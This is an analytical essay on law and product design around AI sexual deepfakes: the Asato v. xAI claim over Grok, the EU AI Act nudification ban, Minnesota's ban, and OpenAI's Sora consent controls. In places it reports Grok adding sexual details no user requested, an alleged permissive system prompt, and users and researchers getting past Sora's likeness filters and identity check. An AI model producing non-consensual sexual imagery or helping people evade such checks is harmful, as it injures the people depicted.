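Jess Asato, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, wants a court to decide what xAI must do to protect her. On 6 January she condemned the undressing of women, and around 11 January users began requesting sexualised pictures of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) describes a video, made from a television interview with her, that shows a group of men assaulting her. According to her filing, Grok added details that no user had requested, such as pulling up her clothing.

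Asato filed her claim at the High Court in London in June 2026, for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Her lawyers focus on Grok's design, particularly its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. They allege that xAI used this prompt to tell Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" and should "assume good intent". If so, xAI dealt with the missing context by telling the model to presume the most innocent explanation.

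In July she also asked for an order requiring xAI to adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). How hard it would be to comply would depend on the order's wording. If it covered only sexualised pictures, xAI could comply by refusing sexual edits of every real person, without having to identify Asato. An order against all manipulated pictures of her would be much harder to follow. Grok would have to recognise her in any photograph or video a user supplied, so xAI would need to keep a record of her face, an odd result for a data protection claim. Such an order would also stop people from using Grok to make satirical pictures of a politician.

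Asato also wants xAI to delete its copies of the images and to stop training on her data. Ending the training wouldn't prevent new images, because another user can give Grok the interview again.

The company, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, filed a defence dated 29 October 2026. Claims Journal reports that the company has removed the images that broke its terms, including a video of Asato being chloroformed. It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the remaining pictures as fictitious and made by AI, so Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It also denies breaching her data protection rights, in part because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replies that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls.

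The two sides disagree about which fact outside the picture matters. SpaceXSI's privacy argument depends on whether a picture is presented as real, since an obviously fake picture deceives nobody. Asato's complaint is about consent, which labeling a picture as fake doesn't provide. If Benn is right that making a sexual deepfake requires the subject's consent, making the pictures without Asato's consent wrongs her even if every viewer knows they are fake.

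But the company's lawyers have attacked a weak point in her case, since Benn also doubts that this wrong is best described as a violation of privacy. The data protection claim may be stronger. Data protection law governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people, and Grok used footage of Asato whether or not the result looked real. She relies partly on Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which requires organisations to build data protection into the design of their systems. Much may depend on whether the court accepts that xAI, and not only its users, decided how Grok used her image.

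### An Amsterdam order that turns on consent

On 26 March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court granted an interim order to Offlimits, a Dutch charity that combats online sexual abuse. The order prohibits sexual imagery in which people are stripped "without having given their explicit permission", according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). X had told the court about its new safeguards, but the judge doubted that they worked. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to make such images, and the penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

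The order protects people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argues that it has worldwide effect in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live and so can't limit the restriction to Dutch residents. Similarly, if a judge prohibits only pictures made without permission, a company that doesn't collect permissions has to refuse to undress anyone. xAI can therefore comply with the order either by refusing all such requests or by building a system that asks the people pictured first.

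### Investigations into the companies

Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by examining how a company prepared for abuse instead of judging each picture. The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vergnolle considers the case a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules, just as its new ban on undressing tools takes effect. Minnesota has also passed a law against such tools. Two US attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. They argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when designing and launching Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

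The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the Act requires X to assess the risk that its service will spread illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse and CSAM, and remove such material quickly once it knows about it. Ofcom can therefore find a breach without establishing who consented to each of several million pictures. It can ask, for example, whether X considered what strangers would do with a tool that altered other people's photographs.

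The investigation, however, covers only X, while users could also make sexual pictures in Grok's own app and on its website. In February, Ofcom (2026) noted that the Online Safety Act is limited in how it applies to AI chatbots, which is one reason the power to extend the law to AI services matters.

On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It had also been examining whether X protected children from pornography, and had found that users who had not proved they were adults could access some age-restricted material. This problem was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom has made no findings on the duties it set aside and may return to them.

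If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X failed in its remaining duties, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site in the UK. In October Ofcom was still gathering evidence and planned to publish another update before the end of the year.

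## Two laws on undressing tools, in the European Union and Minnesota

Grok was the most notorious of many tools that can undress people in photographs. In 2026, Minnesota and the European Union both passed laws against such tools. The EU's ban applies only if the person depicted hasn't consented, while Minnesota's applies even if they have.

### Two clauses of the AI Act

The EU ban is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The regulation adds two points to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

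Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It prohibits them where the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The consent must be for that particular generation or edit, so a woman who agreed to pose for a nude photograph has not agreed to an AI-made one. Article 5(1)(bb) prohibits systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, regardless of consent.

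These two points match the distinction between context-dependent and intrinsic harms. Point (ba) applies when an image realistically shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent, so one of two identical images can be lawful and the other not. Point (bb) does not depend on consent.

Even so, point (bb) depends partly on context, though never on whether a child agreed. It exempts people who have a lawful reason under national law to make the material, for example to investigate a crime or to test whether a system complies with the ban. It also takes its definition of CSAM from a 2011 EU directive, under which a picture of a child's sexual organs counts only if it is for primarily sexual purposes, so a photograph in a medical textbook is not CSAM.

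### Bikinis, cartoons and brighter photographs

The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, narrow point (ba). They limit intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban doesn't cover a realistic picture of a woman in underwear or swimwear if it reveals none of these and shows no sexually explicit activity. "Put her in a bikini", a typical request in the Grok incident, would therefore often produce a picture that the ban doesn't cover. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reports that AI images of Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni in lingerie had brought sexualised deepfakes back into the headlines. The ban might not cover those images either, depending on what the lingerie showed.

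"Realistic" refers to the depiction of the person's face, voice or body, so the setting doesn't have to be believable. A lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would count, but a cartoon would not. SpaceXSI argued against Jess Asato that viewers would recognise the pictures as fictitious, but that argument would probably not help a company here.

Under a further exclusion in Article 5(1b), an edit to an already intimate picture doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of any sexual activity. This ban therefore doesn't cover brightening a nude photograph or changing its background, even without the subject's consent. A classifier that receives only the finished picture can't apply this rule, because the picture could be a brightened nude or a holiday photograph from which a tool removed the clothes. An image-editing tool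 also receives the original and can compare the two. Erasing nudity from a model's weights prevents even the edits that the ban excludes, because a model that can't draw nudity can't return the brightened photograph.

### The test for providers

A provider, roughly a company that develops an AI system and offers it to others, doesn't break the law merely because its system can produce the prohibited material. The test has up to three steps:

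1. Is producing such material the system's intended purpose? If so, the provider may not offer it.
2. If not, is such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification? If it isn't, the ban doesn't apply.
3. If it is, does the system have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome and correct any misuse that people observe or report? If it doesn't, the provider may not offer it.

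An app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph fails at the first step. A general image editor usually reaches the third step, because after the Grok incident no provider could plausibly claim that undressing was unforeseeable.

The recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get around them. The regulation gives no figure for "sufficiently", so it is unclear whether a regulator would accept, for example, the 0.52% failure rate in OpenAI's own test with sexual prompts. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't settle this, since they predate both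 points.

For open-weight models, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If personalizing a model on a few photographs doesn't count, a provider would be responsible for what its model does after such training. The Sprigatito result suggests that filtering the training data might then not be enough. The recitals do make some allowance, because the corrective measures expected of a provider depend on how it released the system.

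The rule for deployers, who use an AI system in their work, is narrower. They break it only if they use the system in order to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that makes perfume adverts using an image editor with weak safeguards does not break this rule, even if the editor accidentally produces a nude. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so most people who undress an acquaintance's photograph at home fall under criminal law rather than this ban.

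### Complying when consent is invisible

A provider can comply without knowing whether anyone consented, because point (ba) can't apply if its system never produces an image for which *L(x)* is True. The law permits consensual images but doesn't require anyone to offer them.

Erasing nudity is one way to do this, and it suits the EU's definition better than it would have suited the pictures on X, many of which showed swimwear. But it would also remove nudes of invented people and artistic nudes, which the recitals deliberately leave lawful. It probably wouldn't be enough for a hosted service, since determined users might bring the nudity back and a provider must also respond to reports of misuse. Erasure makes more sense for an open-weight model, whose users can run it without any filter. The recitals don't mention editing a model's weights, but their list only gives examples, and they say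 the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing a system's technical capabilities.

A hosted service would do better to refuse sexual images of identifiable people, while still allowing invented nudes and anatomical drawings. If the provider reliably checks uploads, prompts and finished pictures, and acts on complaints, it should satisfy the test without having to consider consent.

Only a provider that wants to offer intimate pictures of real people has to check consent. Under the recitals, it should distribute the system in a way that enables "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person depicted. A checkbox for users to declare that they have permission would hardly be enough, since the user may not be that person. The provider would have to confirm that the person consenting is the one in the picture, and keep a record that complies with data protection law.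 Even then, the record might not show that a partner had pressured that person into agreeing, in which case the consent wasn't freely given.

### Support for the ban and objections to the omnibus

Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Tech Policy Press that the ban is about intended purpose and use, "not the technology itself". This is true of deployers and purpose-built apps, but the third step also makes providers responsible for what a general tool can do if they don't add safeguards.

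In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban. They argued that sexualised deepfakes overwhelmingly affect women and discourage them from taking part in democratic life, but said lawmakers should design the ban to spare legitimate uses. The final recitals partly address this by giving medical simulations and apps for trying on clothes as examples of uses the ban needn't affect.

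The same group was much more critical of the law that contains the ban. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis that a network of digital rights organisations published in June, concludes that the omnibus should never have been proposed and that it weakens the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* calls the harms "real and severe", but objects that lawmakers added the new prohibitions to a supposedly technical simplification when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. The objection is to how the EU made the law and to the safeguards it delayed at the same time, so it doesn't count against the consent rule.

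### Minnesota bans the tool

Minnesota's law, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture with it, or from nudifying one for them. Nudifying means altering or generating a picture to show an intimate part that an original image of an identifiable person didn't show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

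Minnesota's law has no consent exception, so a company is liable even if a woman uploads her own photograph and asks its app to undress it. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the people depicted can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages. The law also has no equivalent of the EU's safeguards test. If a company receives a million requests to undress people and its safeguards stop all but one in 100,000, ten pictures get through and the penalty could reach $5 million, though the same safeguards might well satisfy an EU regulator.

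The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal statute on sexual assault, which lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The version first introduced, the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota House Bill HF1606* (2025), instead used the definition in the state's law on sexual deepfakes, which covers only the genitals, pubic area, anus and female nipples. Including the inner thigh makes sense for unwanted touching, but when the list is applied to pictures, it covers many images of people in ordinary swimwear.

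Minnesota's law exempts services that require substantial technological or artistic skill from the user. The state gives Photoshop as an example of software that people may still use. The law therefore also depends on a fact outside the image, in this case how somebody made the picture rather than whether its subject agreed.

The table compares the material that each law targets. In the EU, whether a provider is liable also depends on its safeguards.

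| Picture of an identifiable adult | EU | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI nude, no consent | Yes | Yes |
| The same nude, with explicit consent | No | Yes |
| Clothed woman edited into an ordinary bikini, no consent | Usually no | Yes, on the state's reading |
| Existing nude photograph made brighter, no consent | No | No |
| Nude made by hand with skilled editing, no consent | No | No |

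### xAI's objections and the state's reasons

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the company called it "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records its main arguments and replies to them. xAI accepted that the state may try to stop people from spreading fake nudes of real people without their consent. But it argued that existing state and federal laws already do this with less effect on speech, and that Minnesota's new law reaches many pictures that harm nobody.

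The state's case starts with three women who told legislators that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual pictures of them and dozens of others. One said that he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Another missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping to identify and notify the other women. The state argues that the harm happens when the tool makes the picture, as Benn's view of consent also implies. On this view, laws against sharing come too late. They also require somebody to find the picture, and criminal penalties require an identifiable offender, yet more than half of victims don't know who targeted them.

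The state also answers the free speech objection by saying that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what people may express, much as US law restricts software for breaking the locks on DVDs. People can still make the same point by other means. xAI itself calls Grok's image generator a tool, and the state argues that offering such a tool to the public isn't speech. If the courts agree, they will apply a more lenient test to the law than they would to a ban on particular content.

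xAI's objection about consent is the most relevant to erasure, since a law that bans a capability blocks harmless pictures too. The state replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. This is a good answer for most people, because the substitute is cheap and nearly identical. It works less well where no camera could take the picture, as when a patient wants to see how her chest might look after reconstructive surgery. Unless the software demands enough skill to qualify for the exemption, a realistic preview made from a clothed photograph could break Minnesota's law. The EU's recitals expressly allow medical simulations with consent.

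The company also complained that the law covers pictures without nudity and has no exception for art, medicine, journalism or politics. One of its examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state says that parody is exempt because a reasonable person wouldn't take it as fact. That doesn't seem to follow, because the law's test is whether viewers would believe that the intimate part belongs to the person. They might know that the scene is a joke and still believe that a lifelike chest is the politician's own. The state's argument that a satirist can make the picture by hand is stronger.

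The state accepts that the law is broad in its treatment of swimwear and defends that breadth. It argues that a competitive swimmer chooses to appear in a swimsuit, while a fully clothed person whom an AI tool puts into one does not. This explains well what was wrong with Grok's bikini pictures, but the argument depends on the person's choice, and the law applies regardless of what the person chose.

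xAI's last complaint is that a company can be liable even if it forbids undressing and enforces that rule. In reply, the state points to xAI's own figures for 2026, which include 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children. Those figures suggest that the company can detect a lot of abuse. They don't show that any company could prevent all of it, which is what the penalties assume.

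### How the courts have responded

On 29 July xAI asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have blocked the law before it took effect. A federal judge denied the request two days later in *Order* (Frank, 2026). xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and the judge thought this delay suggested that the harm to the company was not immediate.

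On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law for the rest of the case. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the finding that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". But Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026) reports that Frank then declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal.

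The Eighth Circuit appeals court disagreed and put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges were worried about consent, swimwear or something else.

Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that the law had changed Grok in the state before the September ruling. According to the state's memorandum, xAI admits it can disable the relevant feature selectively. A company that hosts its own model can therefore comply with a ban on a capability by switching off access to it, without erasing anything from the model's weights.

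### Banning the capability or the non-consensual use

Minnesota's approach is easier to enforce because a court doesn't have to determine what a woman agreed to, and a company can't defend itself with a doubtful consent form. The ACLU of Minnesota's statement supporting the bill, *HF 1606* (2026), describes the technology as a means of making non-consensual images, which implies that consensual ones are rare.

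For nudes, that is close to the truth. Tech Policy Press reports that 98% of AI pornographic videos online are non-consensual. If the same were true of requests to undressing tools, a complete ban would block about one harmless picture for every 49 harmful ones. The real share could be lower, because people who make pictures of themselves may not post them. But even at 80%, a ban would block four harmful pictures for each harmless one, and the harm is serious. Leaving out a consent exception therefore does little harm.

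An online shop may let customers upload photographs of themselves to see how they would look in a bikini, and nearly all of those pictures are harmless. As the state reads it, Minnesota's law would still apply if the customer was fully dressed in the original. The EU's recitals protect such try-on apps, but they exclude all non-explicit swimwear pictures from the ban, including many of those that humiliated women on X.

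Consent is a more useful legal test for bikini pictures than for nudes, because many more of the people in bikini pictures want them. A ban on sexualised swimwear edits made without the subject's consent would have covered the pictures on X without affecting the shop. The EU instead applies its consent test only to the more explicit images, where a provider can refuse every request and lose little.

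## Asking the person depicted, in OpenAI's image and video tools

A company that wants to offer pictures of real people has to find out who agrees to be depicted. OpenAI tried this in Sora, a social app for AI-generated videos, which let people give other users permission to use their faces and voices and later withdraw it. The app ran only from 30 September 2025 to 26 April 2026, but OpenAI described its controls in detail and outsiders began testing them within hours.

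### How a person gave permission

OpenAI called the feature "cameos", then renamed it "characters" after a legal challenge from a company called Cameo, iAfrica reports. To enrol, users made a short recording in the app. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), this recording verified their identity and captured their likeness. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) adds that users had to follow a series of instructions while recording. This was presumably meant to stop impostors from using an old clip of somebody else.

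The user then chose who else could use the likeness. OpenAI's product page *Characters* lists four settings: only the user, people the user approves, mutual followers, or everyone. Sora could therefore check who was asking and whether consent was on record before it made a video.

Sora was supposed to refuse to depict people who had not enrolled. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes blocks on videos of real people without a cameo, on text prompts for public figures, and on uploaded photographs that showed a realistic person. Refusing by default, with a register of exceptions, is the design that looked best in the Grok case, but Sora applied it to all videos, not only sexual ones.

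In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that users could revoke access to their likeness at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included it, even other people's unpublished drafts. OpenAI described revoking and deleting as separate powers, which suggests that an existing video stayed up until its subject deleted it. Axios reported that subjects could also approve uses of their likeness, but in its own posts OpenAI promised only review and deletion.

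### One friend in two scenes

According to 9to5Mac, enrolled people at first had almost no control over what others did with their likenesses, and OpenAI added limits after this caused problems. Users could write instructions, such as "never in violent or political content", and could turn on a Strict mode, which OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes as limiting embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance.

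Suppose Ruth enrols, approves her friend Dan, and writes the instruction about violence and politics. Dan first asks for a video of Ruth conducting an orchestra of geese, then for one of her crying at her office and begging her boss not to sack her.

| Control | Ruth conducts the geese | Ruth begs for her job |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the likeness | Dan may | Dan may |
| General safety filters | Nothing to block | Probably nothing to block |
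| Ruth's written instruction | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Strict mode, if on | Probably allows it | Should block it, if the mode covers Dan |
| Ruth's review | She keeps it | She deletes it |

It is unclear whether Strict mode covers Dan. OpenAI says its tighter rules are for "users you don't follow", and Ruth probably follows her friend, but it also promises protection on the same page "no matter who's using your character".

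If Sora generates the office video, Ruth can delete it while it is still a draft, which Dan can't download. If he publishes it before she looks, other people may save copies, and deleting the video from Sora won't remove those. She can then take Dan off her list, which stops him from making new videos of her but lets her keep the geese video.

Her permission covered one scene and not the other, although both involved the same friend and the same face. Her wishes can also change. If Ruth leaves the job on good terms, she may want the office scene for her farewell party. Strict mode could still block it, because a rule against embarrassing scenes depends on what the video shows. In the earlier notation, strict mode works like another *L(x)*, with the same risk of over-blocking. Its advantage over erasure is that Ruth chooses it herself and it affects only videos of her. Only her review of the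 draft can take account of what she wants that day, and she can't review it until the video exists.

### Videos of people who had not agreed

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some users got around the limits on public figures in the first hours after the launch. In the best-known case, Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, told the actors' union SAG-AFTRA that people were generating his voice and likeness without his consent.

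On 20 October 2025 Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent organisations issued a joint statement, published by SAG-AFTRA (2025). OpenAI expressed regret and said that its policy had required people to opt in from the start. The failure was therefore in the software, which had not enforced the policy. According to del Barco (2025), OpenAI said the right to decide "how and whether they can be simulated" applied to all individuals, not just performers.

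OpenAI's published tests did not measure how often Sora produced a recognisable person who hadn't enrolled. In the system card, OpenAI reports that the safeguards stopped 98.4% of forbidden sexual videos that used a likeness, and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones. It gives similar figures for violence, self-harm and extremism.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found Sora's filters on public figures inconsistent. The Decoder's *The long predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* reports that Sora blocked the name of Ukraine's president, but that a vague description produced a lookalike at least once. NewsGuard couldn't repeat this on 15 and 16 October, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem. Blocking names is a weak defence when the model can generate the person's likeness, because people can describe someone without naming them.

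More seriously, the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender passed the identity check within 24 hours while posing as well-known executives and entertainers, and succeeded with every likeness it tried. According to Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, OpenAI replied that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening Sora.

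Reality Defender has a commercial interest in such results, and the results don't show how often ordinary users did the same. But a false enrolment does more damage than a video that slips past a filter, because the impostor becomes the registered owner of the face and can let everyone use it and review the drafts. The real person has no account through which to see any of this.

### Who decides for the dead

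Sora's block on public figures did not stop users from depicting dead ones. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) mentions fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police.

Users also made a video in which police confronted Jake Paul, a boxer and influencer, over an invented hit-and-run. The scene resembles the one of King and the police, but King could not give or refuse permission, while Paul had given it and seemed to enjoy the results (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*).

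On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that Sora was blocking videos of King. OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but thought that families should have the final say. Sora could depict the dead until an authorised representative asked OpenAI to exclude them, whereas living people had to opt in. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI hadn't explained who counted as a historical figure and who counted as a public figure.

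King's daughter Bernice said that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech". That fairly describes the grocery theft, but the block also prevents a history teacher from using the tools to re-enact one of his speeches. Erasing him from the weights would have the same defect, although OpenAI could more easily lift the block for a use the estate approves.

An heir's refusal isn't King's, and heirs may have interests of their own. In California, according to NPR, they own the rights to a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after the celebrity's death. A better reason to listen to families is that these videos can distress living relatives, whether or not anyone can wrong the dead. AI videos of the actor Robin Williams distressed his daughter Zelda, whatever he would have thought of them, and she publicly asked people to stop sending them to her. But a rule based on requests doesn't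 protect a dead person who has no relatives to make one.

### The opt-out list for still images

Six months before Sora's launch, OpenAI had chosen the opposite default for still images of living public figures. It added image generation to its GPT-4o model on 25 March 2025 and described the safeguards in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it was "not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures". It instead applied the safeguards it already used for editing photographs of people. Willison considered this much more permissive than the policy for DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator.

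Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). OpenAI had been refusing whole categories of sensitive request, and now wanted to refuse only what was likely to hurt somebody in practice. Jang argued that broad restrictions feel safe because nobody sees the harmless things people would have made without them. With public figures, news, satire and the subject's own interests are hard to separate. OpenAI didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it created a list and let anyone its models could depict ask to join it.

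Jang applied similar reasoning to swastikas, which can appear in hateful pictures and in history lessons. This is the argument about over-blocking, made from inside a company that has to set the rules. It is persuasive on satire, but less so as a way of finding out what people want, because most people never change a default.

Suppose a model can depict 1,000 people, of whom 600 would object and 400 would be happy to appear, and only 5% of each group ever contacts the company. With an opt-out, 30 objectors are protected, but the other 570 can be depicted against their wishes. With an opt-in, all 600 objectors are protected, but only 20 of the 400 willing people can be depicted. Although both rules are meant to follow each person's choice, the default decides the outcome for the 950 people who never contact the company.

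SAG-AFTRA's leaders objected that "Opt-out isn't consent". According to TheWrap, they were mainly criticizing Sora's treatment of copyrighted work, but they applied the same principle to faces and voices. They also gave OpenAI credit for its cameos. They are right about lifelike videos with cloned voices. An obvious caricature of a president is different, because hardly any politician would opt in to ridicule. An opt-out does less harm to satire, though politicians can still use it to block cartoons they dislike.

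The list did little for private people, who are at risk mainly from uploaded photographs.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, doesn't mention the opt-out list, so it is unclear whether the company still keeps one. The card treats more convincing deepfakes of real people as a new risk and says that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive ones break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI enforces these rules with much the same checks it described for Images 2.5 in September, none of which involves asking the person depicted.

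In a test with deliberately difficult prompts, the model's standard mode produced 685 forbidden images of all kinds in 3,112 attempts (22%), and the checks caught 658 of them (96.1%). A slower mode that reasons first produced 464 in 6,944 attempts (7%), but the checks caught only 87.5% of those. In both modes, about 99% of attempts ended safely.

### What it costs to ask

People have to hand over a recording of their face and voice to give consent in a form that software can check. A stronger identity check would make impersonation harder but require more data. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher quoted by Ostrovsky, favours making users of such platforms sign in with verified identification, which would also help the authorities trace abuse. He acknowledges that this means giving up some anonymity. Many people would reasonably decide not to give up this much for an app that makes comic videos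 of friends, and an opt-in system lets them stay out.

On 23 March 2026 OpenAI weakened that protection for people who had not enrolled. In *Creating with Sora safely*, OpenAI announced that users could now turn uploaded photographs of family and friends into videos, after attesting that they had the consent of the people shown. The subject doesn't have to record anything, but OpenAI hears only from the person who wants the video. Dan could tick the box for the office scene as easily as for the geese, and OpenAI promised only enrolled people a view of other people's drafts. It applied stricter content rules to uploaded photographs than to enrolled likenesses, which is sensible when the evidence of consent is so weak.

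The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the consent scheme was workable. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that the company also dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT. The likeness controls might otherwise have continued there.

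The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled its service for outside developers to end on 24 September. That service never had the likeness controls. *Sora 2 API*, an October 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes rules that blocked the service from generating any real person or accepting pictures with human faces.

OpenAI promises in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* to permanently delete users' data after any final export period. That should eventually remove the face recordings, but it can't remove copies of videos that people saved elsewhere.

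OpenAI enforced the controls on its servers, not in the model. It said at the launch that Sora 2 could observe a video of a person and insert them into any scene, and that this worked for "any human, animal or object". If the company had published the weights, people could have run the model without any check of Ruth's settings. Open-weight image models can already be used this way. After Dan was off Ruth's list, he could fine-tune one at home on a few of her holiday photographs and make a still of the office scene, and she would not receive a draft to delete.

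## Fabricated evidence in courts and expense claims

Courts and finance departments rely on records of what happened, and both now receive false ones made with AI. The consent register that can protect Ruth's face doesn't help an insurer whose customer generates a picture of damage to his own car. As in the car-crash example, the harm comes from presenting the picture as a real photograph, not from a lack of consent.

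### The witness in exhibit 6A

Ariel and Maridol Mendones were representing themselves in a lawsuit against the property company Cushman & Wakefield in Alameda County, California. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Their exhibits included videos that supposedly showed witnesses testifying. Austin reports in *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected AI had altered or created nine of the exhibits.

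Some of the signs were visible or audible. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes the judge describing a speaker who was monotone, didn't pause where people normally would, and seemed "generally robotic". EDRM, a group for professionals who handle electronic evidence, quotes her comparing three videos of a supposed witness, Geri Haas. Exhibit 36 appeared to show a real conversation, but in exhibits 6A and 6C the face lacked expression and the video looped.

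Other signs came from outside the pictures. At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some witnesses were dead or that she could not contact them. On 11 July, Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the files. eDiscovery Today (2025), which published Austin's article, quotes Kolakowski's reasoning about the metadata, the technical details a device stores with a file. According to the metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had recorded exhibit 6A. Apple's built-in AI features require iOS 18 and at least an iPhone 15 Pro, so they couldn't explain the video's oddities.

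On 9 September Kolakowski dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring it again, according to Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* Legal Tech News' *Alameda County Judge Says Plaintiff Used AI-Generated Fake Evidence, Tosses Case* (2025) reports that she wanted to show "zero tolerance" for deepfakes offered as evidence. Excluding the videos and letting the case continue would have been a poor deterrent, because it would have left the plaintiffs no worse off than if they had never submitted them. She did not refer the plaintiffs to prosecutors. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she hadn't proved that AI made the videos, but she refused on 6 November, according to Briefly's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*, whose headline wrongly blames lawyers.

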